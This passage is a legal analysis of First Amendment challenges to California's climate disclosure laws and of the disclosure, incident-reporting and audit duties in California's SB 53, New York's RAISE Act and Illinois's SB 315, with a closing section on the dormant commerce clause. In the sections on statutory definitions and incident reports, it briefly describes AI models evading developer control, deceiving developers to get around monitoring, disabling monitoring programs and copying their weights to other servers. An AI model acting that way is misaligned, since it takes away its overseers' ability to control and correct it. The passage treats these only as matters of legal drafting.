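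| Scope 3 | Other emissions by suppliers, customers and others the company deals with | Wheat farms and packaging factories | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk report | Threats from climate change to the company's finances, and its response | The effect of drought on the price of flour | Probably unconstitutional |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles, refused to block either law. He treated all the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, along with the more lenient *Zauderer* test for SB 253, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026). That November the Ninth Circuit put the climate-risk law on hold during the appeal but let SB 253 proceed. The business groups then withdrew an emergency request to the Supreme Court, according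 to Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that reports on Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), quotes her remark that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets." High emissions may signal lower returns to an investor.

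At oral argument the Chamber had objected that the reports were not closely tied to any product or transaction. Its lawyer said the disclosures applied to "every product" and had no connection with an advertisement or an offer, according to Mondaq's *What's next for SB 253 and SB 261*. Nguyen's reasoning meets this objection by treating investment as the relevant transaction. That reasoning extends beyond climate, since a fact that no customer would consider when buying bread may still matter to someone buying shares in the bakery.

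Nguyen also noted that the law did not make any company "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions," or endorse California's climate policy. She had in mind requirements like one in a federal rule on minerals from central Africa. It made some companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'," meaning that the minerals in them might have financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The D.C. Circuit struck down that requirement in 2014, and again in 2015 after a rehearing, because it made companies condemn themselves. The court left most of the rule's other reporting duties in place. A company that reports its tons of carbon dioxide does not have to condemn itself, even if readers use the figure to criticize it.

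Because the reports were commercial speech, Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny. California gave three reasons for requiring them, and she accepted two: giving investors accurate information and reducing emissions. She credited studies in which mandatory reporting of Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions led companies to cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. This evidence helped California show that its law would work.

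The state's other reason was to prevent misleading speech. That reason failed because California had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The state complained that some companies use environmentally friendly branding while lobbying against climate laws, but Nguyen did not consider that inherently misleading.

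If the Supreme Court hears the Oregon drug-pricing case and decides that correcting an imbalance of information is not reason enough to compel speech, California would have to defend SB 253 mainly as a way to reduce pollution. Its best evidence would then be the 7% to 8% figure for emissions cuts.

The Chamber also argued that California could have limited the disclosure duty to publicly traded companies, or estimated companies' emissions itself. Nguyen rejected both arguments. She did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the duty passed the stricter test.

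Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on both 2024 panels, disagreed with this part of the ruling and would have blocked both climate laws completely.

### Emissions by suppliers and customers

Nguyen treated Scope 3 reports as noncommercial speech because, in her view, they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and have too little to do with the reporting company's own operations and its dealings with investors. She therefore applied strict scrutiny. She was willing to assume that California's reasons were compelling, but held that the reporting duty was not narrowly tailored to them.

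One problem was data quality. Companies would have to collect figures from suppliers and contractors, or estimate them from industry averages. A bakery chain knows how much gas its ovens burn but not how much diesel a farmer's tractor burns. Nguyen thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty when California had less burdensome options, such as relying on voluntary reports or publishing its own estimates.

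State estimates would presumably use many of the same industry averages and be no more accurate. But they would not force a company to speak, and under strict scrutiny the government must show that such an alternative would not work. The Chamber had also suggested state estimates for companies' own emissions, but that suggestion failed under the more lenient test that applied there. The company also has better data about its own ovens than the state does.

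Nguyen's other main objection, that the connection between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions is "too attenuated," is easier to dispute. Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025) reports that investors demand these figures and that 48% of large-cap firms (those with a high stock market value) already publish them. ESG Today's *Why California's Scope 3 Reporting Needs a Clear Start* estimates that Scope 3 makes up around 90% of a typical company's climate footprint, and adds that climate shocks often hit a company through its suppliers or customers. Investors in the bakery chain might well care more about emissions from growing its wheat than about those from its ovens.

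The 48% figure also helps the Chamber, because it suggests that many companies will report without being required to. According to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*, California answered that voluntary reports are not standardized, consistent or verified, and that its laws "fill that gap." This answer is more convincing for a company's own emissions than for Scope 3. A standard method would make Scope 3 reports easier to compare, but many of the numbers would still be estimates.

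California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. It could try to supply some later in the case, because the ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed requiring Scope 3 reports in certain circumstances, but dropped the requirement from its final rule in March 2024.

Critics say the ruling lets large polluters stay silent. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, headlined its story "Corporations Win 'Free Speech' Right To Hide Pollution." A 2026 summary with the same title by SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, gives the example of fossil fuel companies, whose Scope 3 emissions include those from cars and coal plants. The headline overstates the ruling, since companies must still report what they emit themselves, but for an oil company that leaves out most of the emissions its product causes.

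### Reports on climate risk

All three judges agreed that California probably could not enforce SB 261. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reported their view that the law forced companies to make "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject. Nguyen contrasted the reports SB 261 requires with figures for past emissions. A company would have to predict uncertain events, such as new laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its business model and strategy. She described the result as "subjective ideological assessments" and applied strict scrutiny.

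The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supports limited government, had argued that companies would have to "parrot the State's views on climate change or explain their disagreement." The law required companies to follow a recognized reporting framework and explain any omissions, so a company that thought such frameworks exaggerated the danger would have to write as though it agreed or say publicly that it did not.

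Supporters of the law denied that it required companies to give an opinion on climate change. U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* made this argument, and California's lawyer illustrated it at oral argument with the war in Ukraine. A company can report that a war threatens its business without taking a side in it. The comparison works well for physical risks, since a bakery can warn that drought may raise the price of flour without entering a political debate. It works less well for strategy, because a company that must explain how climate change should affect its plans has to decide how seriously to take the problem and what governments are likely to do about it.

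The need to make predictions cannot fully explain why SB 261 failed. Federal securities law already requires public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which often include possible lawsuits and new regulations. If every compelled prediction were noncommercial speech, many of those disclosures would be in doubt too. On a narrower reading of the opinion, SB 261 failed because it combined predictions with value judgments on a divisive subject, within a framework the state chose.

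The law also failed because California had other ways to reach its goals. It could encourage companies to report voluntarily, circulate what they had already disclosed, or reduce emissions by regulating them directly. An emissions limit would cost many companies far more than writing a report, but it is milder under the First Amendment because it restricts conduct and leaves companies free to say what they like about climate change.

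### How to tell facts from judgments

FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that the judges looked for a line between standardized factual data and narrative that depends on judgment. That distinction helps explain why the climate-risk requirement failed, since it called for opinions, even though they were about the company's own business. It does not explain why the Scope 3 requirement failed, because Scope 3 reports consist largely of numbers. That requirement failed because the numbers described other companies' conduct. The requirement that companies report their own emissions survived because the reports were factual, concerned the company's own operations and had a clear use for investors.

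Even those reports involve some judgment. Watershed, which sells emissions-reporting software, advises companies to document their accounting standard, their base year and their assumptions about how much carbon the power grid emits. Two careful accountants could arrive at different totals for the same company. The ruling therefore suggests that a figure can be factual even if it depends on technical choices, as long as companies can produce it without taking a position on a public controversy.

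The boundary around a company's own operations is also not entirely clear. Scope 2 emissions come from power plants that usually belong to someone else. They are still more closely connected to the company than most Scope 3 emissions, because the company buys the electricity, decides how much to use and can measure it with a meter.

To apply these distinctions, suppose a state required large companies to publish the number of workers injured at their plants each year. The count would be factual and concern the company's own operations, and investors could use it to judge the risk of lawsuits or strikes. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state would need evidence that publishing the count informs investors or reduces injuries.

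If the same companies also had to count injuries at every supplier, the duty would look much more like Scope 3 reporting, especially if they had to guess the numbers. The state would have a better case if it required companies to disclose only the injury records they already collect from suppliers. Those records would be more reliable than industry averages, though they would still describe other companies' conduct.

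A duty to explain how injury risk should shape a company's strategy would be harder to classify. It would require prediction and judgment, as SB 261 does, but workplace safety is less politically divisive than climate change. Nguyen did not have to decide whether a compelled judgment on an uncontroversial subject also triggers strict scrutiny. The remark in *NetChoice* that some risk reports might be acceptable suggests that it does not always.

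### What happens next

The Chamber called the ruling an "important victory" and said it would seek permanent injunctions. Ceres, a sustainable-business nonprofit that had filed a brief defending the laws, restated its support. Both sides can now present more evidence to Judge Wright, who has not yet decided whether either law is constitutional.

Wright must also decide whether Scope 3 is "severable," meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it is not, he would probably have to block the whole law, including the requirement the Ninth Circuit had just allowed, that companies report their own emissions. Watershed expects the rest to survive because SB 253 sets separate timelines for the different scopes. The first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, the day after the ruling, and Scope 3 reporting was to start in 2027.

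Either side could ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the deadline at around 23 November and thought a petition likely because the judges had disagreed. The Climate Litigation Database listed none as of 18 November. Morrison Foerster notes that California's legislature may propose similar legislation in 2027.

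## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, provision by provision

In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own emissions, but not their views on climate risk. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers both to publish the results of tests they have run and to assess disasters that have never happened. A developer challenging one of these laws would therefore have a much better case against the duty to assess disasters than against the duty to publish test results.

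### What the three laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet them.

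All three laws concern "catastrophic risk." According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
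- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The topics include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

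When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information if they explain what kind of material they removed and why.

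Two kinds of report go to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which are:

- deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights;
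- deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large developers.

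New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the deployment ban and largely copies SB 53.

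The compromise made the law easier to attack on speech grounds. A developer challenging the ban would first have had to show that releasing a model is speech. Most of the remaining duties require developers to write something, which plainly involves speech.

The amended act also requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their major owners and help pay for the office. The office can consider adding reporting or publication duties. Registration had opened by November 2026, when Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

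MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped an independent audit requirement that had appeared in earlier drafts. Illinois adopted one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first audit requirement in a state AI law. The table compares the three laws, using the Illinois text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

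| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
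| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Objections and replies so far

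The trade groups that opposed Illinois's bill mostly criticized its audits. Akerman, which analyzed the bill shortly before Pritzker signed it, quotes three of them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association said the state had no auditing standards or qualified evaluators, and urged it to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, called the system "all liability and no standards." TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private companies would have to make "highly subjective determinations." None of these objections is a First Amendment argument, but TechNet's could easily become one, since courts are more suspicious of compelled judgments than of compelled facts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has based its criticism of state AI laws mainly on the commerce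 clause.

xAI's suit over AB 2013 contains the most far-reaching speech argument. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer with Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that one could plausibly say xAI wants no government disclosure requirements for AI. He thinks xAI will probably lose, but worries that repeated requests for injunctions could cause these laws to go in and out of effect unpredictably while models become more capable. xAI's trade-secret claim is less of a threat to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

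Akerman defends the Illinois law against the speech argument. It says the law requires developers to describe their adopted protocols, audit findings and incidents, but not to take an ideological position. It contrasts these requirements with the social media reports in *X Corp.* and with Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since repealed and replaced with a narrower law. But Akerman was writing five months before the climate ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit found SB 261 probably unconstitutional even though it also required companies to describe their own risks and plans.

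No developer seems to have sued over any of the three laws. Developers have reasons to wait, since New York's law is not yet in force and Akerman does not expect courts to look seriously at the Illinois law before mid-2027. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill.

### Publishing a safety framework

No court has applied the First Amendment to any of these duties, so the assessments below are inferences from rulings on other laws.

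Much of a safety framework is factual, such as who approves a release or how the company protects its weights. This information concerns the company's own operations, and customers and investors could use it. A court following the reasoning of the climate ruling would probably treat it as commercial speech and apply intermediate scrutiny.

The thresholds are harder to defend because a developer can't decide when a model becomes dangerous without forming an opinion about which disasters are plausible. A company that regards loss of control as science fiction must still describe how it manages the risk that its models will circumvent oversight. It could compare this duty to SB 261 and ask a court to apply strict scrutiny.

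The weapons part of the definition provides another ground for challenge. A chatbot helps someone build a weapon mainly through what it writes, so a developer must decide which outputs are too dangerous and explain how it will prevent them. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit objected to a similar duty concerning content that might harm children.

California can reply that developers choose their own thresholds. A company may write that it considers loss of control very unlikely and plan accordingly, whereas SB 261 required companies to use a recognized reporting framework. SB 53 also defines catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage, and excludes information already public in a similar form. Expert help with a nerve agent is very different from the lawful content at issue in *NetChoice*.

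Even under intermediate scrutiny, California would need evidence that publishing frameworks does some good. In the climate case, it had studies showing that companies cut their emissions after they had to report them, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. That goal makes policymakers the main audience, which weakens the claim that this is commercial speech. The legislature's findings mention consumers only once. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to connect disclosures to products and to the people who evaluate them, and SB 53 would be easier to defend if its findings did so.

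The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A developer could cite this as proof that the law is unnecessary, although the legislature said in the same finding that not all of the major developers report enough. A company that already publishes a framework would also have difficulty arguing that the duty is a heavy burden.

A safer law would require each developer to publish whatever framework it has, or state that it has none. This would follow the suggestion in *X Corp.* that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies. The drawback is that a careless company could comply by publishing a single sentence. Legislators could address this by separately requiring conduct, such as testing models before release.

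### Following the framework

A developer that promises to test whether every model could help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, breaks the law through its conduct. Courts would probably treat most of the duty to keep such promises as a rule about conduct and apply a lenient standard, or at most *O'Brien*.

California could compare the duty to a company's obligation to follow its own privacy policy, which regulators enforce. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 requires the developer to make the promises. A developer might argue that the law punishes candor, since every extra commitment exposes it to another penalty. This is a serious policy objection but a weaker constitutional one, because a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version.

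Some promises in developers' frameworks concern what a model writes. If a developer promises that its model will refuse certain questions and the model answers them, a penalty for breaking that promise would partly punish the answers. The developer could claim that the outputs are protected speech. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting penalties to commitments about testing, security and staffing.

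The duty to justify changes is also vulnerable because it requires reasons as well as facts. A developer that weakens a safeguard because a rival has released a similar model would have to defend that choice in public. The state could instead require only the date and text of the change.

SB 53 puts the duties to write, follow and publish a framework in a single sentence. Separating them would help the duty to follow the framework survive if a court blocked the duty to publish it. The act has a severability clause, but a judge could apply it more easily if the duties were in separate provisions.

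### Test results and risk assessments

SB 53 lists assessments and their results next to each other, but a court might treat them very differently.

Suppose a developer asks its model 100 questions about why virus experiments fail, and the model answers 70 correctly. That score is a fact about the developer's own product. A court would probably apply *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* to a requirement to disclose it, and California would have a good chance of winning under either.

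The developer would argue that the score is misleading. Experts disagree about whether a model that does well on such questions would help an amateur make a virus, just as scientists disagreed about acrylamide. The score may also change with the wording of the questions or the tools the model can use. But a score is not a warning, and the developer can explain these limits in the summary it writes. In the climate case, Judge Nguyen accepted emissions figures that also depend on technical choices.

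SB 53 does not specify whether "results" means scores or conclusions. Legislators could make the disclosure duty more clearly factual by requiring developers to name each test and report its conditions, the score and who ran the test.

A catastrophic-risk assessment goes further because it involves a prediction. The developer might conclude, for example, that its model does not materially increase the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. The duty to publish such a prediction is probably the hardest part of SB 53 to defend.

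California could argue that the summary only reports what the developer already concluded in an assessment under its own framework. But any compelled opinion can be described as a report of what the speaker thinks. The platforms in *X Corp.* would also have been reporting existing policies, and the Ninth Circuit still objected that the law made them reveal opinions on contentious issues.

Much may therefore depend on whether catastrophic AI risk is a contentious issue. Akerman says no one seems to dispute that developers should have a policy for it. That may be true, but people disagree sharply about how large the risk is, and a judge could liken it to climate change. A judge who read the climate ruling more narrowly could note that SB 53 lets each company choose its own method, and could compare the summaries to the business-risk disclosures that public companies already have to make. A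 court could apply either strict or intermediate scrutiny.

A court applying strict scrutiny could find a less restrictive alternative in SB 53 itself, since developers already send their internal-use assessments to the state in confidence. California could have them submit their overall judgment about a released model the same way. The public report would then list the tests the developer ran, any of the developer's own thresholds that the model crossed, and the safeguards the developer added. Customers would no longer see the company's conclusion, but they would still see most of the evidence behind it.

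### False statements about risk

The rule against false statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. If a developer's own tests show that its model can help make a virus, and it then tells customers that the model cannot, the developer has no serious First Amendment defense, because the statement is misleading commercial speech.

But the rule covers interviews, speeches and testimony to legislators as well as marketing. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

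If a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears about the company's models are exaggerated, an attorney general who disagreed could call the article misleading. SB 53 protects only statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere but careless claim could cost the company up to $1 million. That is a low standard of fault for speech in a public debate. A politician suing a newspaper for defamation would have to prove that the paper knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

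California's closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had denied in press releases and letters that workers at its suppliers' factories were mistreated, and an activist sued for false advertising. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the denials were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding that question.

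The rule is probably valid for marketing, statements to investors and the documents that SB 53 requires. To protect it from constitutional challenges over other statements, legislators could exclude opinions and require proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site and can limit its note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

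A court would probably apply a lenient test to the duty to let an auditor inspect records, because that is mostly conduct and public companies have had their accounts audited since the 1930s. The duty to publish the result is different, because the developer must put the auditor's criticism on its own website.

The developer could cite *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. Illinois would answer that California had given the space to a critic of the utility. Here the developer selects the auditor, and the report concerns the developer's own compliance with the law.

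Parts of the report are factual, such as whether the company published its framework on time, but others require judgment. The auditor must assess the developer's "internal controls," a term the act does not otherwise define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. The audit also covers the act's prohibition on false statements, so the auditor may have to decide whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk were misleading. A court might apply intermediate scrutiny to the factual findings and a stricter standard to the rest.

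Illinois could avoid much of this dispute by having the auditor send the redacted report to the state, which would publish it. The developer would still have to cooperate but would not have to repeat the auditor's opinions. Illinois could also make the audit more factual by defining "internal controls" as a checklist, with items such as whether a named executive can delay a release.

### Reports that only officials see

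The Supreme Court considered how far confidentiality reduces the burden of a reporting duty in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

California required charities that raised money in the state to give the attorney general a list of their major donors. The state promised to keep the lists private but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a promise of confidentiality may reduce the burden on donors but does not remove it. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet the state hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. It could have asked for a particular charity's list when it suspected wrongdoing. The requirement therefore failed exacting scrutiny, a test for compelled disclosure of associations that is somewhat milder than strict scrutiny.

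A developer reporting an incident does not reveal who supports a cause, so the decision does not apply directly. Its reasoning about how closely a disclosure rule must fit its purpose could still matter, and SB 53's incident reports compare well on that point. Perhaps a dozen large developers and a few smaller ones must file them, and only after an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report.

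Other industries have filed reports like these for decades. Medical device manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days when a device may have caused a death or serious injury. Consumer product makers have 24 hours to report certain dangerous defects. Banks must report transactions they suspect are criminal and may not tell the customer. Courts have rarely treated such duties as a First Amendment problem. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment adviser's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stressed that only the agency would receive the information.

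The banking rule also shows that a confidential report can require some judgment, since a bank has to decide what looks suspicious. The developer could cite the confidential reports in *NetChoice*, but those concerned lawful content that children might see. A court would probably treat a report about stolen weights and an injured person much like one about a faulty pacemaker, and uphold the duty to report.

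The incident duty is most open to challenge where it covers models that deceive their developers. The company must decide whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and explain why it qualifies as an incident. Engineers could easily disagree about the risk. Legislators could instead list observable events, such as a model disabling a monitoring program or copying its weights to another server. They could also adopt the medical device rule that filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm.

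The quarterly summaries of internal risk are harder to defend. They require predictions and concern models that the company may not be selling, so California cannot easily call them commercial speech. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not these summaries. A developer could compare the summaries to the donor lists that California collected and rarely used.

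California would reply that nobody outside the company can observe these risks, so the state has no other way to learn about them. Developers also set their own schedule and need only summarize assessments they have made. The state's argument would be stronger if the law required officials to review each summary, and if the summaries described facts, such as which systems a model can control and how often monitoring failed.

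The confidentiality provisions also have gaps. SB 53 exempts incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services from the public records law, but an urgent report may go to the police or another agency, and the exemption does not mention reports sent there. New York's exemption for internal-risk summaries cites the section on public transparency reports, although the duty to file the summaries is in the next section. Each state could fix its gap with a short amendment.

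Like the rule in the donor case, New York's registration duty requires identifying people. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, and the act's records exemption does not mention these lists. People usually own shares as an investment, not to support a cause, so a freedom-of-association claim would probably fail. The developer might do better by challenging the rule that it may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed. If models are speech, that rule looks like a license requirement for speaking. The act gives officials no express power to reject a complete filing, which helps the state, but it lets them decide what information a complete filing must contain. A fixed list of required information would remove most of that discretion.

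## State laws and the national market

A developer that lost its speech claims against SB 53 or the RAISE Act could still argue that one state may not set the rules for models used across the country. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that this limits state laws even where Congress has passed nothing. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause. Congress can also preempt, or displace, state laws by passing its own.

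### The case against state-by-state rules

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, is a leading advocate of this view. The firm argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national market for AI models while states police harmful uses. It names proposals in California and New York that it considers vulnerable. The firm often stresses compliance costs for startups, but most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large developers.

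Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, makes an argument that suits large developers better. On Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, he points out that training a second frontier model to satisfy one state could cost a billion dollars. If California's rules change how a company trains its only model, people everywhere get the changed version. The Supreme Court's most important recent ruling on the subject concerned pork, and Frazier contrasts AI models with pig pens, which farmers can rebuild.

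### The pork case

In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. The ban applies to pork from anywhere, and because California produces very little, most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued (Gibson Dunn, 2023). They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. They did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers.

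All nine justices rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Gorsuch explained that the older cases the farmers cited involved states protecting local businesses. New York, for example, once barred dealers from reselling milk they had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. He also noted that many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere. A state's income tax may lead a company to move, and its environmental rules may determine where a manufacturer builds a factory.

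Three grounds for a challenge remain:

- Discrimination: a law that favors local businesses over outside competitors will nearly always fail.
- Excessive burden: under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.
- Direct control: a state may not directly regulate transactions that have no connection with it.

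The justices disagreed about the burden test. Gorsuch, Barrett and one other justice thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The other six kept the test in some form, and four of them would have let the farmers try to prove their case. Barrett agreed with those four that the farmers had described a substantial burden, but the farmers lost 5–4 because she thought a court could not weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

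Frazier's argument therefore fits the burden test better than it fits the rule the Court rejected. It also departs from *Ross* less than it first appears to. The farmers in that case said that meat from a single pig goes to buyers in many states, so they would have to raise most pigs to California's standard. They lost, but their argument persuaded several justices to take the burden seriously.

In *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Arnold & Porter, a law firm advising a startup trade group, considers the limits that survive *Ross*. One bars states from controlling conduct that takes place wholly in other states, and two Minnesota cases help show how far it reaches.

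Minnesota prohibited excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached consumers in the state, even if the manufacturer sold them to a wholesaler elsewhere. In an *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023), Judge Patrick Schiltz found that the law probably regulated transactions wholly outside Minnesota, and he barred the state from enforcing it on the basis of those sales. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, upheld his order in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). By contrast, in *Cookware Sustainability Alliance v. Kessler* (2025), another federal judge in Minnesota refused to block the state's ban on in-state sales of cookware containing PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals.

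### Duties on developers that offer a model in the state

A state is in a strong position when it requires information from any developer offering a model to its residents, as California's AB 2013 does. The law treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and a company that objects can stop offering its model in California. Readers in every state will be able to see the required summary once it is online, but *Ross* allows much larger out-of-state effects.

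SB 53 is slightly more open to constitutional challenge because it defines a frontier developer by the model the company trains, whether or not anyone in California uses that model. A court could avoid the problem by reading the law to cover only developers based or doing business in California. Several of the largest developers are based there, and a state has broad power over companies within its borders.

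A developer probably could not avoid these duties under the burden test either. Writing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. Differences between state rules add work, but a company can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that meets New York's and Illinois's usual deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's longer one. A developer would have a better case if one state required something that another prohibited.

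A challenger would also need evidence, because it has to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive. In *The Evidence Gap*, a16z acknowledges that judges rarely have the data to compare a law's costs with its benefits, and urges policymakers to supply it. Until they do, the lack of data mostly helps the states.

### A state order that halts a model everywhere

New York removed the RAISE Act's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, but another state could adopt a similar ban. Whether it survived a constitutional challenge would depend heavily on which users it covered.

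An order to stop serving people in California would resemble Proposition 12. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. Developers often can, which lets them follow one state's law without changing what they offer elsewhere. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI's chatbot had changed in Minnesota before a judge ruled on the state's ban. That change involved one feature, but a rule about training would be much harder to confine to a single state.

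The developer might decide it cannot afford to run a model without Californian customers and withdraw it completely. *Ross* suggests that a state does not violate the Constitution merely because a company makes that choice, though a judge could count the loss of the model nationwide as part of the burden.

A state order to stop serving a model to everyone would be much harder to defend. The closest precedent is *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). Illinois had given a state official power to block certain takeover offers, including offers to shareholders in other states. The Supreme Court struck the law down under the burden test because it let Illinois decide whether an offer could "proceed anywhere." The Court also held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting those out-of-state shareholders. The law failed even though the target company was based in Illinois, so a state cannot assume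 that it may halt a model nationwide just because the developer is based there.

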